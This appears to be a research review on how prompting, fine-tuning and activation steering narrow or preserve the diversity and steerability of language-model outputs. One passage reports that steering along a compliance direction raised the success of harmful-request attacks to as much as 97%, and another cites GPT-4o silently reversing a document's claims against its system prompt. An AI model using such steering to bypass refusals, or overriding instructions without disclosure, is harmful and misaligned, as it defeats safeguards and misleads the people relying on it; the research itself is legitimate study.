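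The words that each direction makes more likely help explain this. For achievement, the prompted direction favours obvious terms such as "success", while the intrinsic direction spreads probability over a wider vocabulary, including words such as "project". Steering with the prompted direction makes a model more likely to keep naming the value, while the intrinsic direction makes it more likely to describe situations where the value matters.

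The difference varies across settings. At a temperature of 1, the two directions had the same embedding variation and almost identical EAD. In Llama 3.1 8B, intrinsic steering gave more varied meanings in English but less varied ones in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. When Han and colleagues amplified individual neurons in the main Qwen model, neurons specific to prompted expression produced slightly more varied English than those specific to intrinsic expression.

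### Prompts that never name the value

A system prompt containing the word "achievement" might narrow the vocabulary simply by supplying that word. To test this, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that described behaviour without naming the value or using its usual keywords. For achievement, they described someone who looks for difficult tasks and feels most satisfied when others recognise the results. They extracted new directions from the responses and compared the three kinds of steering in a separate run.

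| Source of the steering direction | Distinct 2-grams | EAD, 2-grams | Entropy, 2-grams | Embedding variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value prompt (intrinsic) | 0.346 | 0.422 | 8.68 | 0.036 |
| Prompt that names the value | 0.280 | 0.322 | 8.16 | 0.034 |
| Prompt that only describes behaviour | 0.348 | 0.400 | 8.48 | 0.035 |

Han and colleagues describe the improvement as slight and conclude that the narrowing is a basic property of steering by instructions. Their figures can be read more hopefully, since the behavioural description closed about 78% of the gap in EAD, about 61% of the gap in entropy, and all of the gap in distinct 2-grams. Their conclusion is supported instead by the vocabulary that each direction favours, which remained much narrower than for the intrinsic direction.

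A developer can easily test this by changing "You value honesty" to "When you do not know something, you tell the user, even if they would prefer a confident answer." The new wording may produce the same behaviour with less repetition of the word "honesty". Han and colleagues tested the idea through steering on one model, so a developer should compare both wordings directly.

In ordinary responses, without steering, the main model's distinct 2-grams fell from 0.439 to 0.418 (about 5%) and its embedding variation from 0.823 to 0.792 (about 4%) when a system prompt prioritised a value. Average length barely changed. The EAD score fell from 0.887 to 0.313, but a drop that large is impossible to reconcile with the small change in distinct 2-grams at nearly the same length, so it is probably an error.

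This is the most direct evidence that a value prompt makes an aligned model's output a little less varied. But the unprompted responses did not have to express the value at all, so the comparison has the same problem of unequal strength as Arora and colleagues' count. Both studies also compared responses to different prompts, so neither measured per-input diversity, which would matter to a retiree who asks for a hobby several times.

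### Stronger compliance from prompted directions

For each of the ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one to isolate what the prompt adds. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, so they could not reflect only the content of each value. The researchers suspected that the common part made the model follow system prompts more closely in general.

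They tested this with harmful requests and system prompts that encouraged the model to comply. Steering along the average difference raised the success rate of these attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 13% to 97% on one benchmark, and on the Qwen model from 27% to 89%. It also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but did not help with strict formatting instructions that the models could not follow anyway.

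This may explain why prompting is effective but produces somewhat repetitive outputs. The prompt pushes the model to follow the instruction, and the easiest way to follow an instruction to prioritise security is to talk about security.

The results do not show that training a value into a model preserves more variety than prompting for it, because Han and colleagues did not train any model toward a chosen value. They steered models that were already aligned, and their intrinsic directions came from whatever those models had learned in earlier training. DPO on honesty pairs might strengthen the intrinsic direction, or it might teach the model a few stock phrases and have an effect more like that of the prompted direction. Extracting directions from a model before and after such training would help settle this.

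### Characters, emotions and teaching materials

Maiya and colleagues trained models toward chosen characters and compared them with models given system prompts. A judge found the trained models' responses more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 57% for Gemma 3 4B. The trained models also stayed in character more often when the user told them to stop role-playing. These results don't show whether a trained model can still adopt a different view on request.

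By contrast, Berczi and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt for GPT-4.1 did at least as well as fine-tuning on every measure of identity, including tests that asked the model to step out of character. GPT-4.1 is much more capable than the three models Maiya and colleagues tested, and may follow system prompts better. The fine-tuning methods also differed, so neither result settles which approach is more robust.

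Maiya and colleagues found that different models became more alike after training, though they did not measure how varied each model's answers were. They had each model choose between two traits at a time from a set of about 150, such as "methodical" or "excitable", and ranked the traits by how often the model's responses showed them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training toward the loving character. Each model's preferences also became more pronounced.

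Some of this convergence is intended, since a loving assistant should be gentle whichever model it runs on. But the rankings include many traits the developer never mentioned, so models trained on the same description may differ less than a user who consults several of them expects. Maiya and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with system prompts, which might have the same effect.

Most of the 12,000 training transcripts were the model's answers to ten questions about its own character, with a thousand answers to each. The other 2,000 were conversations in which the model played both sides, and these varied much more in style. Maiya and colleagues found that including the conversations made the collapse less severe. They give no figures, but the finding agrees with the earlier evidence that uniform examples produce uniform answers.

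Training on one format can also narrow behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues used SFT or DPO to train models on multiple-choice questions about gambles. When they removed the answer options and asked the models to divide a budget freely, the models often answered in the format of their training data and put the entire budget into the gamble. Similarly, a developer who trains honesty only on factual questions could get a model that gives a stock disclaimer in every other setting.

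*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make a model express emotions such as anger. The fine-tuned model expressed the requested emotion more strongly than the best prompts without examples, but less strongly than a prompt with a few examples. Its answers were lower in quality than those from any prompting method. They were also less varied in wording, partly because the model repeated itself within an answer. The prompt with examples therefore had a stronger effect than fine-tuning while keeping more variety, the opposite of what Arora and colleagues' count suggests. However, the repetition looks like a sign of poor fine-tuning, and better fine-tuning might avoid it.

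The comparison that measures content best comes from education. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the variety of models' outputs closer to that of human teachers' writing, rather than to instill a value. They used 1,477 mathematics problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on student essays. With ordinary prompts, the outputs of six models were on average 51% more similar to each other in meaning than the human-written material was.

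Tan and colleagues then tried prompting and training as remedies. One prompt used verbalized sampling, and another asked for 20 responses that represented diverse teaching values. They trained with either SFT on the human-written examples or DPO with a human example as the preferred answer and a model's own answer as the rejected one. They discarded unacceptable outputs and masked details such as names and numbers, so that changing a name would not count as variety.

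Both approaches made the outputs more varied, but mostly on the surface. Most problems and comments still called for the same few kinds of student work. Comments that called only for a mechanical correction, such as fixing a spelling mistake, already made up 48% of the teachers' feedback and 73% of the models' feedback under ordinary prompts. Both approaches mainly produced new wording for common requests like these, and in some cases increased their share.

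The human examples may be part of the reason. If nearly half of the teachers' comments ask for corrections, a model trained to imitate them will learn to ask for corrections often, and a prompt for "diverse" feedback doesn't specify which rarer kinds to include. A developer could name the missing kinds of task in the prompt, such as asking a student to connect two ideas, or give them more weight in the training data.

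## Prompting a model after one-sided fine-tuning

Developers usually keep prompting a model after training a value into it, and training and prompting together often instil the value more strongly than either does alone. But training can also change how well later prompts work. A narrow default does little harm if a prompt can override it, so the harm from training is hard to judge without also testing how well prompts can still override that default.

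Dierking and colleagues give the example of a recipe assistant, which may suggest dishes with meat when it has no information about the user but should switch to vegan dishes when told that the user is vegan. Two things can go wrong. In default collapse, the model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. In steerability loss, the model becomes worse at adopting a perspective that the prompt specifies.

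Suppose one assistant suggests chicken 95% of the time on a neutral prompt but never to a vegan. Another suggests chicken half the time, including to vegans. The second has more per-input diversity on the neutral prompt but is worse for vegans.

### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training causes both problems. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. The questions are based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students reviewed them.

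| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question the leader | Defer to the leader |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Keep plans flexible | Fix plans in advance |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Long-term orientation | Honour present commitments | Work for future benefits |
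| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which made twelve runs per model. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

They then gave each model three tests on the unseen questions. In the default test, they asked what the model would do and mentioned no pole. In the steering test, they described one pole and told the model to follow it without exception, even against its own preference. A question counted as a success only if the model followed both poles in separate prompts. In the recognition test, they described a pole and asked which of the two actions matched it, again for both poles. The table shows the averages for Llama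 3.1.

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps, each of which used one question. When steering failed, the model chose the side it had been trained on, regardless of the side requested in the prompt. Results for work and family were almost the same as for familiar topics, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 also became harder to steer.

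The damage was milder when the models answered in their own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully adopts the view in question. Llama's default score moved from 4.0 to 6.1 toward the trained side, although it was trained only on multiple-choice questions. When Llama was prompted to take the opposite side, its score for that side fell from 6.3 to 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers stayed steerable for most of training and became less so only at the last two checkpoints.

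Most assistants write prose, so the 0.9% figure exaggerates what users would notice. Still, an answer that scores 5 only leans toward the view the user asked for.

### Training length and the KL penalty

In the DPO experiments, Dierking and colleagues tried β values from 2 down to 0.05 (converted here from their inverse notation). After training, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time at every setting, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

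The most useful result for a developer may be that a strong penalty was enough to install the new default. Weakening the penalty did little more except make the model less steerable. Software commonly defaults to a penalty of 0.1, which is between the two lowest values tested. However, the preference pairs here were unanimous and very clear, and a model might need more pressure to learn a subtler preference.

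The RLHF results are harder to interpret. With a weaker penalty, Llama chose the trained side more often by default (52% of the time at β = 0.2 and 92% at β = 0.001), and its steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster. But in written answers, its final steering score was higher with a weaker penalty, at 5.4 for β = 0.001 compared with 4.3 for β = 0.1.

Some of these models answered poorly. At β = 0.1, Llama assigned only 13% of its next-token probability to the two answer letters, and the judge rejected almost a third of its written answers. The RLHF runs are therefore weak evidence about the best β, but they are better evidence about training length, because steerability declined over training at every setting in both formats.

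Disagreement among raters gave only limited protection. To simulate it, the researchers reversed the preference on a random 25% or 45% of training questions. At β = 0.001, the default reached 93% with 25% of the labels reversed, within a point of the result with unanimous labels, and 70% with 45% reversed. With 25% reversed, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on nearly all questions, so the minority view had mostly disappeared before reinforcement learning began. Random reversals leave a reward model nothing to learn except the majority view, whereas real minorities tend to disagree about particular topics, a pattern it could learn.

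### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to give the opposite view when prompted because it cannot identify which answer fits that view, or because it can identify the answer but does not give it. Dierking and colleagues use the recognition test to separate these two cases. On most questions where steering failed, recognition also failed. On a smaller group of questions, recognition succeeded but steering failed, which looks more like refusal.

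To repair recognition alone, they then trained the final Llama models on questions that described a pole and asked which action matched it. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Written answers also became steerable again, scoring 6.6 in both directions.

The repair had side effects. In one of the twelve runs the trained default fell to 35%, and in another only 21% of the written answers were usable.

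After one-sided fine-tuning, a model that picks the wrong action can probably still tell the two views apart. A model that has learned always to pick the individualist action may also pick it when asked which action is collectivist, because the two prompts look so similar. Late in training, Llama chose the trained action on almost every multiple-choice question, but its written answers still leaned toward the opposite view when the prompt asked for it, which suggests that it still had the knowledge.

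A second experiment, on political survey questions, also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability, because SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Dierking and colleagues say that recognition training may work partly because its prompts resemble the steering prompts. A developer can use recognition training without knowing why it works, but should test it with differently worded prompts.

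Other cases look like plain refusal to comply. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes summaries in which GPT-4o reversed a document's claims without saying so, although its system prompt told it to report the claims without correcting them. According to the paper, the model understood the instruction, but priorities from alignment training overrode it. Recognition training would not obviously help in such cases.

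### Setting a target share for each view

Recognition training leaves the default narrow. To widen it, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching (SDM), in which the developer decides how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises reward while staying near those shares. In the notation used earlier, the objective gains a third term:

J = average reward − β × KL(p ‖ ref) − λ × KL(s ‖ q)

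Here s(v) is the share of the model's answers that express view v, q(v) is the developer's target share, and λ sets how strictly training enforces the target. If s0(v) is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce, the best solution is:

s(v) ∝ s0(v)^(1 − w) × q(v)^w, where w = λ / (β + λ)

In the earlier case, the view held by 60% of raters made up 98% of answers at β = 0.1. If the developer wants an even split, that share falls to about 88% with λ = 0.1 and to 60% with λ = 0.9. If λ stays fixed, no view in the target disappears however small β becomes, although a large reward gap can leave a view with a very small share.

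The target sets only how often each view appears. Within each view, answers keep the relative proportions they would have under RLHF. A recipe assistant could meet a target of 30% vegan dishes even if every vegan dish it suggested were the same lentil soup.

The implementation is less strict than the formula. One language-model judge identifies the prompts that touch on the chosen dimension, and another rates the sampled answers on the seven-point scale. The software pools these ratings across prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt separately would take many more samples. A model could therefore meet the target without varying its views on any one question, by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest.

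Dierking and colleagues tested SDM in two runs, each of which rewarded one pole on one dimension and set a target on another. In the first, the probability of the rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the two goals conflicted. The method looks promising for controlling defaults, but nobody has yet shown that it preserves steerability.

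### Steering ordinary aligned models

The experiments above push a model toward one side of one dimension, with a few hundred questions and a single run per setting. Dierking and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect, and say it does not represent commercial post-training, which mixes many goals. Other researchers have studied models that developers released.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison in *Spectrum Tuning*, using base and aligned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They define steerability as using new information in the prompt to override what a model would otherwise expect, such as predicting a person's answer to a survey question from their earlier answers. On steerability tasks, alignment significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy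 in only 2 of 24, so the aligned models had not become worse at using examples in general.

One remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT that trains the base model on tasks with many valid answers. The data covers more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, poems and random draws. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order, and the model is trained to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit. When it predicts later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, which teaches it to adjust its predictions to them.

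Sorensen and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 22 tasks and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows averages across the three model families.

| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Aligned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

The base models gave varied answers but needed examples to produce valid ones. Spectrum Tuning removed most of that need. It mostly preserved the base models' steerability without improving it, matching their accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons. The tuned models did worse than aligned models on general tests and often missed precise requirements such as a word limit. They seem better suited to generating data or simulating survey respondents than to replacing an assistant.

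Steering by example is harder than following a direct instruction, so these results do not mean that released models ignore a user who says "I'm vegan". Political prompts clearly change their responses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that those with enough data all shifted in the expected direction when the user's biography said liberal or conservative. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that political personas had large but uneven effects, and that some smaller models responded inconsistently to left-libertarian ones. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), models also moved from their defaults but were hard to steer on some dimensions.

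Resistance is strongest where a prompt asks a model to stop acting like a capable, agreeable assistant. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Qwen2.5 14B to answer as a student who struggles with mathematics, and it still got 91% of the problems right. They then amplified the system prompt. At each token, the software computes the scores u(i) twice, once with the developer's prompt and once with a standard assistant prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

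u(i) = u_custom(i) + c × (u_custom(i) − u_default(i))

At c = 2, the weak student's accuracy fell to 11%, but the accuracy of a student meant to be good at mathematics also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. The model also followed formatting instructions less well. The method requires access to the model's scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

Personal advice shows both problems. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, collected 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit. People answered 46% of them with constructive reassurance, whereas GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so for between 91% and almost 100%. In a separate test, Olmo 3 Instruct had six attempts at each situation that called for a constructive challenge, but produced such a challenge in only 8% of these situations. Adding guidance based on a human reply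 to the prompt raised this to 22% or 23%.

Longer training may again be part of the cause. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models' reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell during instruction fine-tuning, particularly when the prompt contradicted what they had memorised. But some alignment training makes a model easier to steer, which fits with how system prompts failed on base models in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

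Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a similar trade-off when models predicted how groups of people would answer questions. Across 13 pairs of base and aligned models, alignment improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed a gain of 6.5 points to alignment's direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to less varied predictions.

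### A before-and-after steering check

A developer can look for steerability loss with a modest test:

1. Write about 100 questions to which people with different views would give different acceptable answers. Include some topics that the training data does not cover.
2. Ask the untrained model each question three times: with no instruction, with a prompt for the view that training will favour, and with a prompt for the opposite view. Let it answer in prose.
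3. Have a person or another model rate each answer from 1 (opposite view) to 7 (favoured view) without knowing which prompt produced it. Count refusals and unusable answers separately.
4. Repeat the test after training, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

These invented averages show two possible outcomes:

| Prompt | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
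| Favoured view | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Opposite view | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Both models have the same new default, but Model A can still serve a user who wants something else, while Model B gives that user an unconvincing answer. The developer could show Model B pairs of answers and ask which one fits the opposite view, swapping their order to cancel any preference for the first. If Model B chooses badly, training it to recognize the right answer is worth trying; otherwise, a different prompt or an earlier checkpoint may be a better remedy.

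The "opposite view" should be something the developer wants the model to retain. An honest assistant doesn't need to be able to deceive its users on request, but it should still be able to write dialogue for a con artist or argue either side of the voting-age debate. Some of the prompts should also resemble real use. For example, a vegan user is more likely to mention being vegan once, several messages before asking for dinner ideas, than to write out a principle for the model to follow.

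## Training and sampling methods that keep diversity

Developers who want a model's answers to stay varied can change the training data, change what training rewards, or use the base model alongside the finished model when generating text. Most of these methods lower quality somewhat or require more computing power. Researchers have tested them mainly on general tasks, such as stories and mathematics, and not on training a value into a model.

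### A different prefix for each example answer

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning* that trying to teach a model variety by training it on several answers to the same prompt can backfire. Learning one answer interferes with learning the others, and the model's answers may converge.

Their remedy is to put a different prefix before each answer. The prefixes mean much the same thing but differ enough for the model to link each one to its own answer. In a made-up dataset of hobbies, for example, "One idea for a new retiree:" might come before the answer "gardening", and "Something to try after leaving work:" before "choirs". Software could then vary the prefix from one user to the next.

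In tests on reasoning models, the method raised diversity by 198% on average and performance by 5.3 percentage points. Adding prefixes only at generation, without training, also helped significantly, so prompting alone can provide part of the benefit, as it does with random strings and personas. The performance gains may not carry over to advice or stories, because they are for reasoning, where varied attempts help a model find a solution.

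### Matching a target distribution

More variety is not always better, because a model can also vary its answers more than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two draws give the same answer:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The collision ratio, R, is the model's collision probability divided by that of a target, such as a human population. If R is above 1, the model repeats itself more than the target does; the paper calls the opposite case, R below 1, over-dispersion. The hobby model's collision probability rose from 22.5% before alignment to 85% after, so R would be about 3.8 if the pre-alignment answers were the target.

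As an example of over-dispersion, suppose 80% of people answer yes to a survey question and 20% answer no. Two people chosen at random give the same answer 68% of the time. Two answers from a model that picks yes or no with equal probability match 50% of the time, so R is about 0.74. The model's answers are more diverse than people's, but they misrepresent what people think.

The paper shows why fine-tuning on limited data can miss in either direction. Let b(y) be the average error in the model's probability for answer y. The expected gap between the two collision probabilities is then:

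gap = variance between training runs + Σ b(y)² + 2 × Σ p(y) b(y)

The variance and the squared errors can only make the model more repetitive. The last term is negative if the model gives common answers too little probability. In the survey example, b is −0.3 for yes and +0.3 for no, so the squared errors add 0.18 and the last term subtracts 0.36. The total is −0.18, which is 50% minus 68%.

The paper also proves that the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. SFT minimises this divergence, so with enough examples from the target, the model's diversity should approach the target's, whether it starts higher or lower.

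To test this, the researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one survey question. Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level, though. The model that started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

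Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models wrote less varied solutions to programming problems than human programmers did, and the Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level. Both experiments used plain SFT on many answers to the same prompts, so the interference that Fan and colleagues describe evidently doesn't always occur.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right answers. A model that said no 80% of the time would match the survey's collision probability but give the opposite result. The method also needs a large sample from the target. In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses the share of each stance, but here the examples determine the shares, so answers from only one or two teacher models would set a narrow target.

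### Preferring good answers that are rare

Developers often build DPO pairs by sampling many answers from the model, scoring them with a reward model, and using the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) change how the pairs are chosen but keep the DPO training itself the same.

Their method, DivPO, has a threshold, ρ, which is a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. Answers within ρ of the top can become the preferred answer, and the software picks the rarest of them. Answers within ρ of the bottom can become the rejected answer, and the software picks the most common. Here is an invented batch:

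| Answer | Reward | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 10 | 60% |
| Singing in a choir | 8.5 | 2% |
| "Try something new" | 3.5 | 30% |
| Watching paint dry | 2 | 1% |

The rewards span 8 points, so at ρ = 25% the good answers score at least 8 and the bad ones at most 4. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer gardening to watching paint dry, but the model already rarely suggests watching paint dry. DivPO would train it to prefer the choir to "Try something new", making a common bad answer less likely and a rare good one more likely.

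The software can estimate how rare an answer is from the model's own probabilities, from how often the answer's words occur in the batch, or by asking a language model.

Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invent random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers then trained the model on freshly sampled answers, using either DivPO or DPO, and drew 10,000 people from each version. On average, 54% of the names, cities and jobs were unique after DivPO, compared with 8.5% after DPO, and the average reward was slightly higher with DivPO. The original model's figure was 24%, but fewer than half of its outputs were in the required format, so it had fewer chances to repeat itself.

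Another test shows the trade-off between diversity and quality. The models listed five words for a story with a given title, and the researchers counted the different words across 16 lists for each title. The last column shows how often a reward model scored a model's list higher than the starting model's list.

| Model | Different words | Average reward | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
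| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 40% |

DivPO at ρ = 30% produces more different words than the starting model and also scores higher on reward. Compared with DPO, it produces 75% more different words but scores about 6% lower on reward, so the choice between them depends on the task. Raising ρ from 10% to 50% steadily increases the number of different words and lowers the reward.

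At a threshold of ρ = 1%, DPO beats DivPO outright, which contradicts Lanchantin and colleagues' claim that DivPO is always at least as diverse at a given quality. The threshold has to be loose enough for the good group to include some unusual answers.

At ρ = 50%, DivPO has a higher average reward than the starting model but loses most comparisons with it. This is probably because the researchers gave a reward of zero to any list without exactly five words, which would lower the starting model's average. Some of DivPO's apparent gain in quality may therefore come from following the format.

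The gain in diversity was also smaller in longer texts. When the untrained Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from each model's words, the stories based on words from DivPO at ρ = 30% were only 6% more varied than those based on the starting model's words, with almost the same reward.

### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

To control the KL penalty's two effects separately, Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the penalty into its two parts:

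KL(p ‖ ref) = H(p, ref) − H(p)

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is high if the model spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy, H(p, ref) = −Σ p(y) log ref(y), is high if the model writes text that the reference model finds improbable. Each part gets its own weight:

J = average reward + α × H(p) − β × H(p, ref)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. In general, the ideal trained model is:

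t(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer gardening to a choir, that the reference model suggests both equally often, and that β is 0.1. If α is also 0.1, the ideal model suggests gardening 98% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the share of raters who prefer gardening.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality fell at higher values. They suggest that noise in the raters' choices may be one reason. Judging from the formula, another may be that raising α also shrinks the power on the reference probabilities, so a low probability under the reference model does less to suppress a piece of text.

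Researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on human preferences with either Soft Preference Learning or DPO, then compared the two on nine pairings of a diversity metric with a quality metric. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine. On six, it also beat every other sampling method they tried, including top-p.

The trade-off is clearer in mathematics. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts. The method is worth considering when someone will sample many answers and can recognise a good one, but less attractive when the user sees only one.

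### Scaling rewards by rarity

In reinforcement learning, a correct answer that appears often in the samples gets more reward in total than one that appears rarely, even if each earns the same reward when it appears. Sinha and colleagues remove this advantage by dividing each reward by the answer's frequency in the batch:

scaled reward = r(y) / max(f(y), ε)

Here f(y) is the share of the batch that gave answer y, and ε is a minimum that keeps very rare answers from getting very large rewards. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gives correct answer A 12 times and correct answer B four times. Each A gets a reward of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4, so the total reward for each answer is 16.

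In the idealised theory, training without a KL penalty can converge to a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good answers would then be equally likely, even if the model initially produced one far more often. A KL penalty pulls the result part of the way back toward the reference model, and the penalty's coefficient, β, controls how far.

The drawback is that the model also keeps producing mediocre answers. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and ten others earn 0.5 each, those ten would make up five-sixths of the output. The method therefore suits tasks where answers either pass or fail.

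Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known set of valid answers. They compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers against each other. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | With scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes from experiments | 16.0 | 43.9 |
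| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These are the largest gains of any training objective described here, but the method needs careful tuning. On the causal task, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the batch size and ε, with no simple pattern. The software also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers or diagrams, but for stories or advice developers would first need a reliable way to sort answers into classes.

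### Why raising the temperature is a weak remedy

A developer with a finished model may try a higher temperature first, because it needs no training. The main problem is that the risk of nonsense at each token adds up over an answer. If, for example, the chance of drawing a nonsensical token is 0.1% at the normal setting and 1% at a higher one, the chance of at least one such token in a 200-token answer rises from 18% to 87%.

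When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a temperature of 1.4 made the doctors more varied, but some stories broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning resembles a temperature applied to whole answers, so it preserves their order of likelihood, which ordinary temperature may not preserve.

Raising the temperature also adds variety mostly in wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, varied the temperature of aligned models and measured the area each model could reach on a plot of diversity against quality, where a larger area is better. The average area was 0.269 when they measured diversity by wording and 0.104 when they measured it by meaning.

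Modest increases in temperature may still be worth trying. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) found in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* that the quality of translations and summaries stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell sharply above it. Someone using 0.6 therefore has some room to raise it, but little room to go above 1.

### Merging the base and aligned models

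The base model still has much of the variety that alignment removed, so several methods combine it with the aligned model. Wang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B and its aligned version. The base model's answers fell into 8.13 classes on average, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model. But the base model's answers were clearly much worse, with a reward model scoring their quality at 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the aligned model.

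Sumita and colleagues combine the weights of the aligned and base models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The combined model takes the layers nearest the input from the aligned model and the rest from the base model. This involves no averaging or further training, so the only setting is the layer at which to switch models.

They tried every split for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Almost every merged model gave answers with more varied meanings than the aligned model's, and taking more layers from the base model generally increased this variety. They then compared the merged models with temperature sampling by the area each method covered on the plot. For Llama 2, merging covered more than twice as much area in every comparison. For Qwen 2.5, merging was better for variety in wording, but for variety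 in meaning it was no better than running the base model at different temperatures.

The quality results cover only translation and summarisation, where users want relatively little variety, so a developer who wants varied stories would have to check the quality of the merged model's stories separately. Sumita and colleagues also tested their aligned models without chat templates, which probably explains why the aligned Qwen model scored below its base model.

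### Switching between models word by word

Wang and colleagues keep the two models separate and switch between them during an answer. Their best rule works as follows:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold, the base model writes the next token.
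3. In all other cases, the aligned model writes it.

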